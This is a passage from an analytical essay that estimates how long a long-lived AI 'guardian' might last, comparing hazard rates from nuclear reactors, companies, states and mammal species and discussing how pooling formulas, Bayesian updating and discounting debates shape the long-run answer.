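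*Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) compares predicted accident rates with the historical record. The makers of three modern reactor designs predicted between 1 and 7 core-damage accidents per 10 million reactor-years. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years and had suffered eight such accidents, a rate of about 5,000 per 10 million reactor-years. Even at the highest predicted rate, the expected number of accidents was about 0.01.

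This comparison is a little unfair to the makers, because their predictions were for new designs and most of the accidents happened in older ones. Raju repeated the analysis assuming that safety improved exponentially over time, and still found it virtually impossible to reconcile the predictions with the record. *General Conclusions*, a chapter from a book on nuclear accidents, finds a smaller gap. It counts 11 core meltdowns in 14,400 reactor-years, which is roughly 10 to 100 times the typical calculated rate of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year.

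The two counts differ because people define "core damage" differently. Raju started from a list of 25 accidents and left out experimental reactors and cases without significant melting of fuel. The 2011 Fukushima accident damaged three reactors, which Raju counts separately because each contributes its own years of operation to the total. Counting them as one accident lowers the rate from 5.2 to 3.9 in 10,000 per year. These choices matter much less than the gap between the record and the makers' predictions.

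The predictions fail largely because they treat faults as independent. In 1966 General Electric reasoned that each of a reactor's three main safety systems would fail once in a hundred years, so all three would fail together in one year in a million. That would be correct if nothing could disable all three at once. At Fukushima, the tsunami knocked out 12 of the 13 backup diesel generators together. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of exactly 12 failing in the same year would be about 1 in 100 billion.

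A guardian's designers could make the same mistake with backup copies. A thousand copies in a thousand places would protect it well against fires and floods, but would not protect it against a flaw in their shared software or an argument that persuades every copy to change its aims. The designers would have to estimate how often such common causes arise, which reactor engineers had trouble doing even for earthquakes and floods, despite their long history.

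Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), writing for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, call probabilistic risk assessment an important tool for supporting decisions. It can help identify which part of a plant to strengthen, even if its estimate of the total risk is much too low. A guardian's designers could use it in the same way.

The prediction for one of Raju's three designs, the French company Areva's EPR, is 7.08 in 10 million per year. This happens to be almost exactly the hazard rate that would give a guardian an even chance of lasting a million years. At the rate actually observed in reactors, the guardian's half-life would be about 1,300 years.

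That figure is an extrapolation, since no reactor has run for even a century. Owners also close their reactors after a few decades. Raju's count rightly ignores these planned closures because they are not accidents, but retiring a guardian would count as a failure. Reactors have also always had trained staff, inspectors and regulators looking after them from outside, and a guardian might have to manage without that help.

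The rate also applies to a single reactor. A fleet of 400 would have a core-damage accident about every five years. If a guardian consisted of 400 separate stations and a serious accident at any one of them could end civilisation, the fleet's rate would be the right one to use. If working stations could take over from failed ones, we would instead need the rate of events that disable every station at once, and the reactor record provides little evidence about that.

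### The classes on one scale

The table converts each rate into a chance of survival, assuming the rate stays constant in every class except people. An asterisk marks figures that extrapolate beyond the data. For states, the thousand-year figure is based on a few very old empires. A million years is about 500 times as long as the longest record for a state. Only the fossil record covers a million years or more.

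The highest company rate is about four million times the lowest mammal rate. Mammal species are the only class with a noticeable chance of lasting a million years based on its observed record, and that record leaves out changes of purpose. The "practically nil" estimates for the other classes are not necessarily precise. A few long-lived exceptions, like Kongo Gumi among companies, could make the true chance of a very long life far higher than a constant rate implies, though still small.

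| Class | Dataset | Hazard rate per year | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years | Main similarity to a guardian | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, all endings | Daepp and colleagues | 6 to 10 in 100 | practically nil* | practically nil* | Outlives its staff | Competes for customers; mergers count as deaths |
| Companies, bankruptcy and liquidation only | Daepp and colleagues | about 5 in 1,000 | under 1%* | practically nil* | Stops working altogether | Changes of purpose don't count |
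| Constitutions | Elkins and colleagues; I-CONnect | 2 to 4 in 100 | practically nil* | practically nil* | Its aims are meant to outlast its authors | Depends on other people to enforce it |
| States and empires | Scheffer and colleagues; Ciliberti | 3 to 5 in 1,000 | 1% to 4% | practically nil* | Holds power over people who may resist | Has rivals; new rulers may continue its work |
| Individual people | Washington State University | 3 in 10,000 at age 30, doubling every 6 to 7 years | practically nil* | practically nil* | A single system that repairs itself | Has no backup copy and can't replace every part |
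| Mammal species | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | 0.02 to 1.8 in 1 million | over 99.8% | 17% to 98% | Survives by replacing its members | Has no task, and can change freely |
| Reactors, observed accidents | Raju; *General Conclusions* | 4 to 8 in 10,000 | 47% to 68%* | practically nil* | A designed machine with backup systems | People maintain it and retire it within decades |
| Reactors, makers' predictions | Raju | 1 to 7 in 10 million | over 99.9%* | 49% to 90%* | Designers would calculate a guardian's safety in a similar way | The accident record contradicts the calculation |

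## Ways of weighting the classes

A forecaster who can't show that one class is the right comparison can use several and give each a weight. The weights add up to 1, and a class weighted 0.4 counts twice as much as one weighted 0.2. The effect of the weights depends on the formula that combines the classes.

### Two pooling formulas

Suppose that n classes give a guardian survival probabilities p₁ to pₙ over some period, with weights w₁ to wₙ. Linear pooling takes the weighted arithmetic mean:

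P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

Geometric pooling uses odds. An event with probability p has odds of o = p/(1 − p), so a probability of 80% means odds of 4, or four to one. The forecaster raises each class's odds to the power of its weight, multiplies the results to get the pooled odds O, and turns those back into a probability:

O = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ, and P = O/(1 + O).

The two formulas can give very different answers. If, for illustration, empires have a half-life of 200 years and lineages one of two million years, a guardian's chance of lasting a thousand years is 3% based on empires and 99.97% based on lineages. With equal weights, the linear pool is about 51.5% and the geometric pool about 91%. The geometric pool is higher because it gives more influence to lopsided odds, and the lineages' odds, about 2,900 to 1 in favour, are much more lopsided than the empires', 31 to 1 against.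 A single class with a probability of exactly 0 makes the geometric pool 0.

### Equal weights and overlapping classes

The simplest rule is to give every class the same weight, but then the answer depends on how finely the forecaster divides the classes. For example, a hazard rate of 8 in 100 per year for companies, or 3 in 100 for constitutions, would give a guardian practically no chance of lasting a thousand years. A rate of 4 in 1,000 for states would give it a 2% chance, 6 in 10,000 for reactor accidents 55%, and 0.4 in a million for mammal species almost 100%. Each rate is within the recorded range for its class. The linear pool with equal weights, which is the average of the five probabilities, is 31%.

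Companies, constitutions and states are all human institutions, so they could share one weight. If human institutions, reactors and species each count for a third, the pooled estimate rises to 52%, even though there is no new evidence about guardians.

A discount makes sense to the extent that two classes repeat the same evidence. One coup can end both a constitution and a dynasty, so the records of constitutions and dynasties partly count the same events. Companies usually fail for other reasons, so merging them fully with states would lose some independent information. The right discount probably lies between none and a full merger, and the forecaster has to judge where.

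Pooling the same five classes geometrically, with equal weights, gives a thousand-year survival probability of less than one in a billion. The result is this low mostly because of companies, whose constant hazard rate of 8% a year gives them a probability of exp(−80), or about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. That figure is not believable, since the construction company Kongo Gumi traded for more than 1,400 years. Geometric pooling is most sensitive to tiny probabilities, which a few decades of company records can't measure.

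### Judged similarity

A forecaster could give more weight to the classes that most resemble a guardian. Green and Armstrong (2004) tested this idea on ordinary forecasts in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*. They sent experts short descriptions of eight real conflicts, most of them disguised. In one, nurses were threatening more strikes over pay. In another, a country was threatening to bomb its upstream neighbour's new dam. For each conflict, the experts chose from three to six possible outcomes.

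Green and Armstrong asked some experts to make predictions unaided. Others listed as many similar cases as they could, rated the similarity of each from 0 to 10, and matched each case's outcome to one of the options. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome of the most similar case as the forecast. The unaided experts were right 32% of the time and the structured method 46%, compared with 28% for random guessing. When an expert had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one, the structured method was right 60% of the time, though there were only 23 such forecasts. The published version (Green and Armstrong, 2007) reported the same success rates.

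The working paper also tested four ways of using all of an expert's analogies instead of just the closest. One method chose the outcome with the highest total similarity rating and was right 39% of the time. The other three did about as well, and all four did worse than using the closest analogy alone. With only eight conflicts, the difference could be due to chance, but the result doesn't support weighting by similarity.

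Relying on one analogy is also risky. Green and Armstrong describe how the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, after comparing the site with Milford Haven in Britain. Two critics pointed out that Milford Haven hadn't been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 the tanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil. Someone estimating how long a guardian would last could make the same mistake by relying on a comparison with an AI system that had run for twenty years without failing.

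Similarity ratings worked better for film revenues. Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, found that they produced better forecasts than regression, the usual statistical method. Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke (2013), in *Deciding How to Decide*, explain how the study worked. Ordinary filmgoers read brief summaries of 19 films, including the plot and the stars, and rated how similar each was to earlier films. If the earlier films had revenues x₁ to xₙ and similarity ratings s₁ to sₙ, the forecast was

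(s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ) / (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ).

This is the linear formula applied to revenues, with each film weighted in proportion to its similarity. The forecasts were on average twice as accurate as those from expert opinion and standard regression, and they were especially good at identifying films that would earn little.

In a separate test on private-equity investments, Lovallo and colleagues found that a whole reference class did better than a few analogies familiar to the investor. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an exercise at one private-equity firm, where a team expected a median return of about 50% on an investment. Comparing it with other investments, the team saw that this was more than double the return on the most similar ones. The investment was still running, so the exercise showed that the team was optimistic compared with the record, but not whether its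 forecast was accurate.

Hazard rates are quantities, like film revenues, so the film study may be the better guide to weighting classes for a guardian. But the filmgoers knew what films are like, and the researchers could wait for the box-office results. People who rate how similar a state is to a guardian know what states are like but have never seen a guardian, and they can't find out whether their ratings were any good.

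The ratings also don't determine which quantity to average. If companies and mammal species get equal ratings, averaging their hazard rates gives a half-life of about 17 years, while averaging their half-lives gives about 870,000 years. Few disagreements about similarity would change the answer by that much.

### Past success and the assumption of one true model

When past predictions can be checked against outcomes, the weights can be based on their accuracy. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) proposes a method for correcting biased sales forecasts. For each company, the method selects the peer group whose forecast distributions are closest to the actual ones.

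Bayesian model averaging is the standard way to turn past success into weights. The forecaster gives each model a starting weight, multiplies it by the probability the model gave to what then happened, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. *Bayesian Model Averaging* gives the original motivation: analysts tend to choose one model and then proceed as if it had generated the data, which makes them overconfident.

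The weights can quickly become lopsided. *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination*, by Monteith, Carroll and colleagues, gives the example of two programs that sort 100 items into categories. One gets 95 right and the other 94. The probability of the results is 0.95^95 × 0.05^5 under the first program and 0.94^94 × 0.06^6 under the second. The first probability is about 17 times as large, so if the programs started with equal weights, one extra correct answer would give the first about 95% of the total weight.

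This happens because the method assumes that exactly one of the models produced all the data. The weights represent doubt about which model that was, which shrinks as data accumulate. In *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, Minka (2002) calls the method "soft model selection" and gives an example in which it goes wrong. Three circles overlap on a page, and a point belongs to a category if it lies inside at least two of them. Each circle is a model that assigns every point inside it to the category. If the three models vote with equal weights, they classify every point correctly. But Bayesian model averaging gradually shifts all the weight to whichever model makes the fewest mistakes, even if the error rates are 20% and 19.99%, so its predictions get worse with more data.

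Model combination drops the assumption that one model is true. Monteith and colleagues took ten decision trees, which are simple classification programs, and gave each a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3, producing 3^10 = 59,049 weighted combinations. They then applied Bayes's rule to the combinations rather than to individual trees. Over 50 data sets, this method averaged 83.9% accuracy, compared with 81.6% for Bayesian model averaging and 82.4% for a single tree. Its improvement over boosting, an older method that gives more accurate trees more weight, was not statistically significant.

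A forecaster who gives a guardian, for example, a 30% chance of having a company's hazard rate and a 70% chance of having a species' hazard rate is using a mixture. This makes the one-true-model assumption, which is that the guardian follows one of several hazard rates and we don't know which. The assumption would be wrong for a guardian that drifts from its purpose as companies do but survives physical damage as species do. A combination of the classes might describe that guardian better, though a forecaster who thinks both causes of failure operate at once could also add their hazard rates.

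Monteith and colleagues could find good combinations because their data sets included the right answers. There is no record of any guardian, so Bayes's rule leaves the starting weights unchanged, whether the forecaster applies it to single classes or to combinations.

### Treating the classes as a sample

A hierarchical model treats the known classes as draws from a wider population of things that last for a while, and the guardian as one more draw, so the forecaster doesn't have to decide which class the guardian belongs to. The forecaster uses the known classes to estimate the centre and spread of the population's hazard rates, then uses both to predict the guardian's rate.

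The rates differ by powers of ten, so their logarithms are easier to work with. For companies, constitutions, states, reactors and mammal species, the base-10 logarithms of the rates above are about −1.1, −1.5, −2.4, −3.2 and −6.4. Their mean is −2.9, or a hazard rate of about 1 in 850 per year. Their standard deviation is 2.1, or a factor of more than 100. If the logarithms in the wider population followed a bell curve with this mean and standard deviation, about two-thirds of new draws would have hazard rates between 1 in 7 and 1 in 110,000 per year.

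Five classes are too few to estimate the mean and the spread reliably. Statisticians allow for this by using Student's t-distribution, which has fatter tails than the bell curve. It gives about a 12% chance that a new draw would have a hazard rate of 7 in 10 million a year or less, low enough for at least an even chance of lasting a million years. But the 12% depends heavily on including mammals. The other four classes lie much closer together, and using only those lowers the chance to about 1.5%.

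The calculation also assumes that all members of a class, such as companies, have the same hazard rate. The guardian would be an individual whose rate could differ from the class average, so the spread should be wider. Tom Davidson argues in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, that a forecaster can be fairly confident if the new case has a strong link to one class whose members are alike. The forecaster should be much less confident if the case has possible links to several classes that differ from each other and also vary internally. The guardian is the second kind of case.

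The main weakness of the hierarchical model is its assumption that the known classes are a fair sample of the population. Forecasters chose those classes partly because records existed for them, not at random. A population that includes both companies and mammals might just as well include languages, religions and mountain ranges. The central hazard rate would rise if forecasters added a few short-lived kinds of institution and fall if they added mountain ranges. Forecasters who use the model therefore have to decide which classes to include instead of how much weight each class deserves.

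### Pooling classes for extinction caused by AI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff used reference classes to estimate the chance that superhuman AGI would cause human extinction, which is also unprecedented. Freitas-Groff collected dozens of individual estimates and grouped them into classes. The table shows the main classes for a fifty-year period.

| Class | What Freitas-Groff counted | Range of estimates | Arithmetic mean |
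|---|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | Species that die out after humans or invasive mammals arrive | 0 to 67% | 6.7% |
| Known extinction threats | Asteroids, supernovae, biological weapons and others | 0 to 0.06% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions | Threatening inventions, none of which has caused extinction | 0.6% to 6% | 3.9% |
| Current AI systems | Incidents so far, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0 to 0.1% | 0.07% |
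| Product defects | Recalls and safety problems in cars, drugs and meat | practically 0 to 59% | 2.3% |

Estimates within a class can differ as much as estimates from different classes. Half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out soon after humans arrived, so one estimate for newly capable species is 50%. But humans are only one of eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven caused no extinctions. He kept the 50% figure along with two others, about 6% from averaging over the great apes and 0.1% from averaging over some 450 species of primate.

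Freitas-Groff started by weighting every class equally. He then reduced the weights of estimates that largely repeated one another, in proportion to the repetition. Finally, he departed from equal weights where he thought the intuitive case for a class was strong enough. He gave the most weight to newly capable species, then to known extinction threats, and far less to the other classes.

The weighted arithmetic mean over all the classes was 3.75%. The geometric mean, calculated from odds, was 0.032%, less than a hundredth as large. The high estimate for newly capable species dominates the arithmetic mean. The tiny estimate for known threats only dilutes that mean, but it lowers the geometric mean by powers of ten. Some estimates were zero, which would have made the geometric mean zero too, so Freitas-Groff winsorised them, replacing each zero with the next-lowest estimate.

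Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough, and it contains at least one error. The geometric mean given for current AI systems, 0.14%, is higher than the highest estimate in that class, which is impossible for a mean. That class had little weight, so the error may not matter much. The gap between 3.75% and 0.032% matters more, because it comes from the choice of formula and would remain if every entry were correct.

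Freitas-Groff also answers the complaint that forecasting from reference classes ends in reference class tennis. He finds the complaint informative but not very damaging. Even among many possible classes, some are more plausible than others, and the spread of their estimates suggests a reasonable range. People can also see which classes they must rely on to reach a high or a low estimate. In his data, for example, someone who relies mainly on the fate of other species under humans should be more worried about AI.

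The argument about a reasonable range is weaker for a guardian, since the classes allow almost any chance of surviving a million years, but the point about reliance still holds. Of the records of actual failures, only the one for mammal species supports a good chance of lasting that long. Anyone who expects a guardian to do so has to explain why it would resemble a species, or give a reason that doesn't come from the classes.

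Freitas-Groff admits that the weights are judgement calls and invites readers to change them in his spreadsheet. He intends the results as a starting point for discussion, which partly answers Yudkowsky's worry that people use the outside view to end it.

### Forecasting AGI from four classes

Davidson estimated how likely it was that someone would develop AGI by the end of 2036. He considered only how long researchers had been trying without success and how much research and computing power they had used. In his simplest model, each year since the field began in 1956 was a trial with the same unknown chance of success. He used four reference classes to choose a starting estimate of that chance.

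Davidson thought the most relevant class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 successful examples, which had taken a median of 75 years. After allowing for having listed only successes, he put the first-year chance at about 1 in 300, with 1 in 50 as an optimistic figure and 1 in 3,000 as a lower limit. Famous mathematical conjectures had the best data, and the chance that mathematicians would solve one in a given year was about 1 in 170. But he doubted that proving a conjecture was much like building AGI, and considered this class the least informative.

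He used the other two classes only to set upper limits. AGI can't be more likely in a given year than transformative technology of any kind, and the history of such technologies suggested a limit of 1 in 130. He also applied his method to every transformative technology that scientists were trying to build in 2020, assuming that there were ten and that the expected number of successes within a decade was below 0.5. That implied a limit of 1 in 100, or 1 in 300 if the expected number was below 0.25.

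Davidson found no precise formula useful for combining these figures. He chose 1 in 300 by judgement, with a preferred range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Under his updating rule, the estimated chance of success after n years of failure is 1/(300 + n). After 64 years, at the end of 2020, it was 1 in 364, and the chance of success within the next 16 years was

1 − (363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379) = 1 − 363/379 ≈ 4%.

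Counting years ignores how fast a field is growing. Davidson therefore built two more models, in which a trial was a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research or in the computing power used to develop the largest system. Their central estimates were 8% and 15%. He gave each of the three models a weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on the possibility that AGI is impossible. A linear pool of the central estimates gives

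0.3 × 4% + 0.3 × 8% + 0.3 × 15% + 0.1 × 0% ≈ 8%.

Davidson's full calculation also adjusted the weights for how surprising the failures so far were under each model, and again gave about 8%. More pessimistic inputs, including weights of 50%, 30%, 0% and 20%, gave 1%, and more optimistic ones gave 18%. He wrote that the weights were "set using intuition" and that other people using his framework would reach different results. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a summary of the work, notes that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the conclusions.

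The forecast is now dated. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expected AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Some researchers expect a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published by Patel the same month, Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. But he also gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, which is higher than the top of Davidson's range for 2036.

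Davidson's method was not necessarily at fault. He deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers were to AGI and expected readers to adjust the result for it. In 2022 most of that evidence seemed to favour a lower figure. Epoch AI criticised the framework's near-term predictions as too high, given that the AI systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. Readers who lowered the 8% for that reason moved away from today's forecasts.

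### What carries over to a guardian

Davidson could combine his classes informally because they roughly agreed. His highest first-year chance, 1 in 50, was 60 times his lowest, 1 in 3,000, and the resulting probabilities of AGI by 2036 ranged only from 0.5% to 12%. Among the five hazard rates used above for a guardian, the highest is 200,000 times the lowest. An informal compromise could be almost any value between them, so a forecaster should state the formula as well as the weights.

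Davidson also had 64 years of failed attempts to learn from, which slightly reduced his estimate of the yearly chance, from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. A forecaster has no comparable record for guardians.

His practice of using some classes only as limits is easier to apply to a guardian. A forecaster may be convinced that a guardian would be at least as durable as a typical state without thinking that it resembles a state in any other way. That belief caps the hazard rate at about 4 in 1,000 per year but doesn't determine how far below the cap the true rate lies. Averaging in the rate for states would be a mistake, because it would raise the estimate based on a class that the forecaster regards only as a worst case.

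The 10% that Davidson set aside for AGI being impossible is harder to copy. If AGI is impossible, its probability by 2036 is zero. A forecaster could likewise reserve some weight for a guardian unlike every class on the list, but that guardian could have any hazard rate. The forecaster would have to choose a rate, or a spread of rates, without any cases to consult.

Freitas-Groff's estimates cover fifty years and Davidson's main forecast covered sixteen, but a guardian might have to last for thousands or millions of years. The choice of formula matters more as the period grows. Suppose a forecaster uses linear pooling to estimate a guardian's chance of lasting a thousand years, and divides the weight between states, which have a 2% chance of surviving that long, and mammal species, which have a chance of almost 100%. To reach an estimate of 90%, the forecaster has to give species about 90%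 of the weight.

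## How the averaging rule decides the long-run answer

If a forecaster pools reference classes linearly, a guardian's chance of surviving a very long time depends almost entirely on the most durable class, even if that class has little weight. Under other averaging rules, the most fragile class can determine the answer instead.

The linear pool describes a mixture, with a single but unknown hazard rate. If class i has hazard rate λᵢ and weight wᵢ, the survival probability is

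S(T) = w₁ exp(−λ₁T) + w₂ exp(−λ₂T) + … + wₙ exp(−λₙT).

Let class 1 be the one with the lowest hazard rate. Taking its exponential out as a common factor gives

S(T) = exp(−λ₁T) × [w₁ + w₂ exp(−(λ₂ − λ₁)T) + … + wₙ exp(−(λₙ − λ₁)T)].

Each difference λᵢ − λ₁ is positive, so every term in the brackets except w₁ shrinks towards zero as T grows. In the long run,

S(T) ≈ w₁ exp(−λ₁T),

which is the weight on the most durable class times that class's own chance of surviving.

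Suppose a forecaster puts 50% of the weight on a hazard rate of 0.07 per year, 40% on 0.003 and 10% on 0.000001. These rates are within the recorded ranges for companies, states and mammal species respectively, but the weights are only illustrative. The table shows how much each class contributes to the guardian's survival probability.

| Period | Companies (50%) | States (40%) | Species (10%) | Total |
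|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 0.05% | 29.6% | 10.0% | 39.7% |
| 1,000 years | practically nil | 2.0% | 10.0% | 12.0% |
| 10,000 years | practically nil | practically nil | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 1 million years | practically nil | practically nil | 3.7% | 3.7% |

Companies stop contributing to the total within about a century, and states within about two thousand years. After that, moving all the weight on states to companies would not change the total.

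Under the same mixture, the guardian has an even chance of failing within about 36 years, but its mean life is about 100,000 years because a tenth of the weight is on a class with a mean life of a million years.

### What the other rules assume

The forecaster could also average the hazard rates, take their geometric mean, or pool the odds geometrically. The next table applies each rule to the same three classes and weights.

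| Rule | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling of survival probabilities | 40% | 12% | 9.9% | 3.7% |
| Geometric mean of the hazard rates | 52% | 0.15% | practically nil | practically nil |
| Geometric pooling of the odds | 10% | 4 in 10¹⁶ | practically nil | practically nil |
| Arithmetic mean of the hazard rates | 2.7% | 2 in 10¹⁶ | practically nil | practically nil |

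At 1,000 years, the highest answer is more than 600 trillion times the lowest.

The arithmetic mean of the hazard rates is about 0.036 per year, nearly all of it from companies. This mean would be the right rate to use if the guardian's class were redrawn every year, with a 50% chance of facing a company's risks that year, a 40% chance of a state's and a 10% chance of a species'. To last a thousand years, the guardian would then have to survive about five hundred years of company risks. In a mixture, the class is drawn once, at the start, and the guardian keeps it permanently.

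The truth could be somewhere in between. If people redesigned the guardian so thoroughly every century that each redesign amounted to a new draw, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be 0.397 to the tenth power, or about 0.01%.

Geometric pooling of the odds gives nearly the same answer as averaging the hazard rates because the tiny survival probability for companies dominates the result, as it did in the earlier five-class example. Geometric pooling makes sense only if good evidence supports the odds from every class, even when those odds are extreme.

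The geometric mean of the hazard rates is 0.0065 per year, which gives a half-life of about 107 years. A forecaster who uses this rule assumes that the guardian has one true rate and that each class gives a rough measurement of it, wrong by some factor. The geometric mean may then be a reasonable best guess, but the forecaster treats it as certain and so ignores the chance that the true rate is far lower. Ignoring that chance makes little difference over a century but a large one over a thousand years.

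The rules also differ in how the forecast changes after a surprise. Suppose the guardian survives its first thousand years. A forecaster who averages the hazard rates with fixed weights would have given this a chance of 2 in 10¹⁶, and would give the same chance for the next thousand years. Geometric pooling with fixed weights has the same defect. Under the mixture, the chance of survival rises from 12% for the first thousand years to 84% for the next thousand, because the guardian has turned out not to be like a company and is probably not like a state.

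This is a good reason to prefer the mixture if the guardian's class is fixed but unknown, though it doesn't show that the class would be fixed.

### Learning from survival

The forecaster can update the weights with Bayes's rule. After T years without failure, the new weight on class i is

wᵢ exp(−λᵢT) / S(T).

After a century, the weight on species rises from 10% to about 25% (0.1 × 0.9999 / 0.397), the weight on states rises from 40% to 75%, and the weight on companies falls from 50% to 0.1%. After a thousand years, species have 83% of the weight.

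The guardian's estimated hazard rate is the average of the class rates under the current weights. It starts at 3.6% per year, falls to 0.23% after a century and reaches about 0.05% after a thousand years. The estimated chance of surviving a further million years rises from 3.7% at the start to 9.3% after the first century. No guardian has become safer, because each class's hazard rate stays the same. The estimates change only because the forecaster revises their opinion about which class the guardian belongs to.

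Demographers see the same effect in populations. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, discuss convicts released from prison, whose rate of reoffending falls with time. Each convict could be gradually becoming less likely to reoffend, or there could be two groups, the reformed and the incorrigible, each with a constant rate. In a numerical example from the paper, 80% of a population has a hazard rate of 0.06 and the rest have a rate of 0.01. The overall rate starts at 0.05 and falls to about 0.014 after 75 units of time, because by then most of the people left are low-risk.

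*An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) applies this result to the fall in death rates during early life.

The same arithmetic applies to a single guardian, with the forecaster's weights replacing the population shares. But a population's makeup changes as it loses its fragile members, whereas a single guardian's class is fixed from the start.

Vaupel and Yashin warn that people may choose bad policies if they assume that a group's overall pattern holds for each member. Suppose that after a quiet century, people want to dismantle their own emergency defences because the guardian's estimated hazard rate has fallen to a fifteenth of its starting value. There would still be about a three in four chance that the guardian was like a state, with a half-life of about 230 years. If so, waiting another century would not make it safer.

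A guardian could also survive a century because it really became sturdier, as in Forethought's "lock-in escape velocity", where rulers use each secure period to prepare for a longer one. Survival alone doesn't show whether the guardian improved or was sturdy from the start.

A population's hazard rate can fall even while some members' own rates are rising. In another of Vaupel and Yashin's examples, half the population has a high constant hazard rate, and the other half has a low one that rises steadily. The rate for the whole population falls at first, as the high-risk half dies off, and later rises. Someone who stopped watching early would see only the fall, although nobody's risk had fallen. *The LR1 Lifetime Distribution* (2026) proves that one family of mixtures, which also combines a constant rate with a rising one, always has this initial fall and eventual rise. A guardian could likewise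 seem safer every decade while its true hazard rate slowly increased.

### The same mathematics in economics

Economists use a discount rate to compare present costs with future benefits. At a rate r, a benefit t years away counts for exp(−rt) of its full value, which has the same form as the probability of surviving t years under a constant hazard rate. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, uses a promised reward to explain the connection. If you have only a 60% chance of receiving it, you should value it at 60% of what it would be worth now.

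In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) proposed averaging the discount factors exp(−rt), instead of the rates, when interest rates centuries from now are unknown. The effective discount rate is then a weighted average of the possible rates, with weights that change over time in the same way as the class weights in the guardian mixture. In the limit, the lowest possible rate has all the weight.

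Weitzman also showed that if each possible rate is constant, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the weighted variance of the possible rates, so it falls fastest when those rates are most spread out.

Gollier (2003) reached the opposite conclusion in *Maximizing the expected net future value*, with an equally simple argument. Suppose a safe project earns 1% a year for 200 years, and the alternative is a market that returns either 5% or 0% a year for the whole period, with equal probability. The project would turn one dollar into about seven. The market would turn it into either one dollar or about 17,000, for an average of more than 8,000, so a planner who maximises expected future wealth should choose the market.

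Averaging the discount factors favours the project. If the true rate is zero, $7 in 200 years is worth $7 today. If it is 5%, the $7 is worth almost nothing. The average of the two values is just over $3.50, which is more than the project costs. In effect, this method discounts the future at about 0.35% a year, while Gollier's discounts it at about 4.6%. The gap widens over longer periods, because this method's effective rate approaches the lowest possible rate and Gollier's approaches the highest.

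Gollier wrote, "I believe that we are both wrong." His reason was that neither criterion was based on people's actual preferences. Averaging future values places all the risk on future generations, while averaging present values places it on the present one, so the choice of discount rate depends on who should bear the risk.

Gollier and Weitzman later settled the conflict together in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates Are Uncertain?* (2009). They assume that people will adjust their spending optimally once they learn the true rate. They weight each possible rate by its probability and by how much an extra dollar would be worth to people if that rate were the true one. With this adjustment, both approaches give the same discount rate, which declines towards its lowest possible value. Under one common assumption about how people value consumption, Weitzman's original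 formula is exactly right.

Most economists in the debate accept something like this conclusion, though they disagree about why. Szekeres (2015), in *When Should the Distant Future Not Be Discounted at Increasing Discount Rates?*, rejects it and argues that governments that have adopted declining discount rates are mistaken.

If the guardian has one of three fixed hazard rates, its chance of surviving is the weighted average of the three survival probabilities, whoever bears the risk, so the economists' conflict doesn't arise. The equivalent of Gollier's calculation would give a different quantity from the one the forecaster wants. It would average exp(λT), the number of guardians people would need to start with to expect one to be left after T years. For the three classes at 1,000 years, that average is more than 10³⁰, nearly all of it from companies. The economists' dispute would matter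 again if people had to decide how much to spend on the guardian, since they would then be comparing costs and benefits for different generations.

A forecaster might also prefer a smooth spread of possible hazard rates to three distinct ones. Said describes a 1998 proposal by Sozou, in which the probability of each possible rate falls off exponentially as the rate increases. If the mean rate is k, the survival probability is

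S(T) = 1/(1 + kT).

With k at 0.036 per year, the mean hazard rate in the three-class example, the guardian would have a 2.7% chance of lasting a thousand years and a 0.003% chance of lasting a million. The lowest rates again dominate in the long run, but the survival probability keeps falling, whereas in the three-class example it levels off and barely changes between 2,000 and 10,000 years. The long-run answer therefore depends on how much probability the forecaster gives to rates very close to zero, and the mean rate isn't enough to determine it.

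### Debates about humanity's future

*The discount rate is not zero*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the same reasoning to how long humanity will last. It argues that the yearly risk of existential catastrophe is unlikely to fall to zero, so humanity's expected future is much smaller than people often claim.

Shulman (2022), in *Comment on 'The discount rate is not zero'*, replied that this conclusion requires near certainty that civilisation will never reach a safe and stable state. His examples include AI police systems that enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years, which are close to a guardian. Shulman thought civilisation more than 50% likely to reach a state that robust. At those odds, its life expectancy would be of nearly the same order of magnitude as if success were certain. He cited Weitzman's result in support.

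Assuming a constant rate can imply far more confidence than anybody has. For example, if the risk of extinction is 50% per century, humanity has about a 1 in 10³⁰¹⁰ chance of surviving for a million years. The chance is this small because the calculation assumes the risk is certain to be 50% in each of the next ten thousand centuries.

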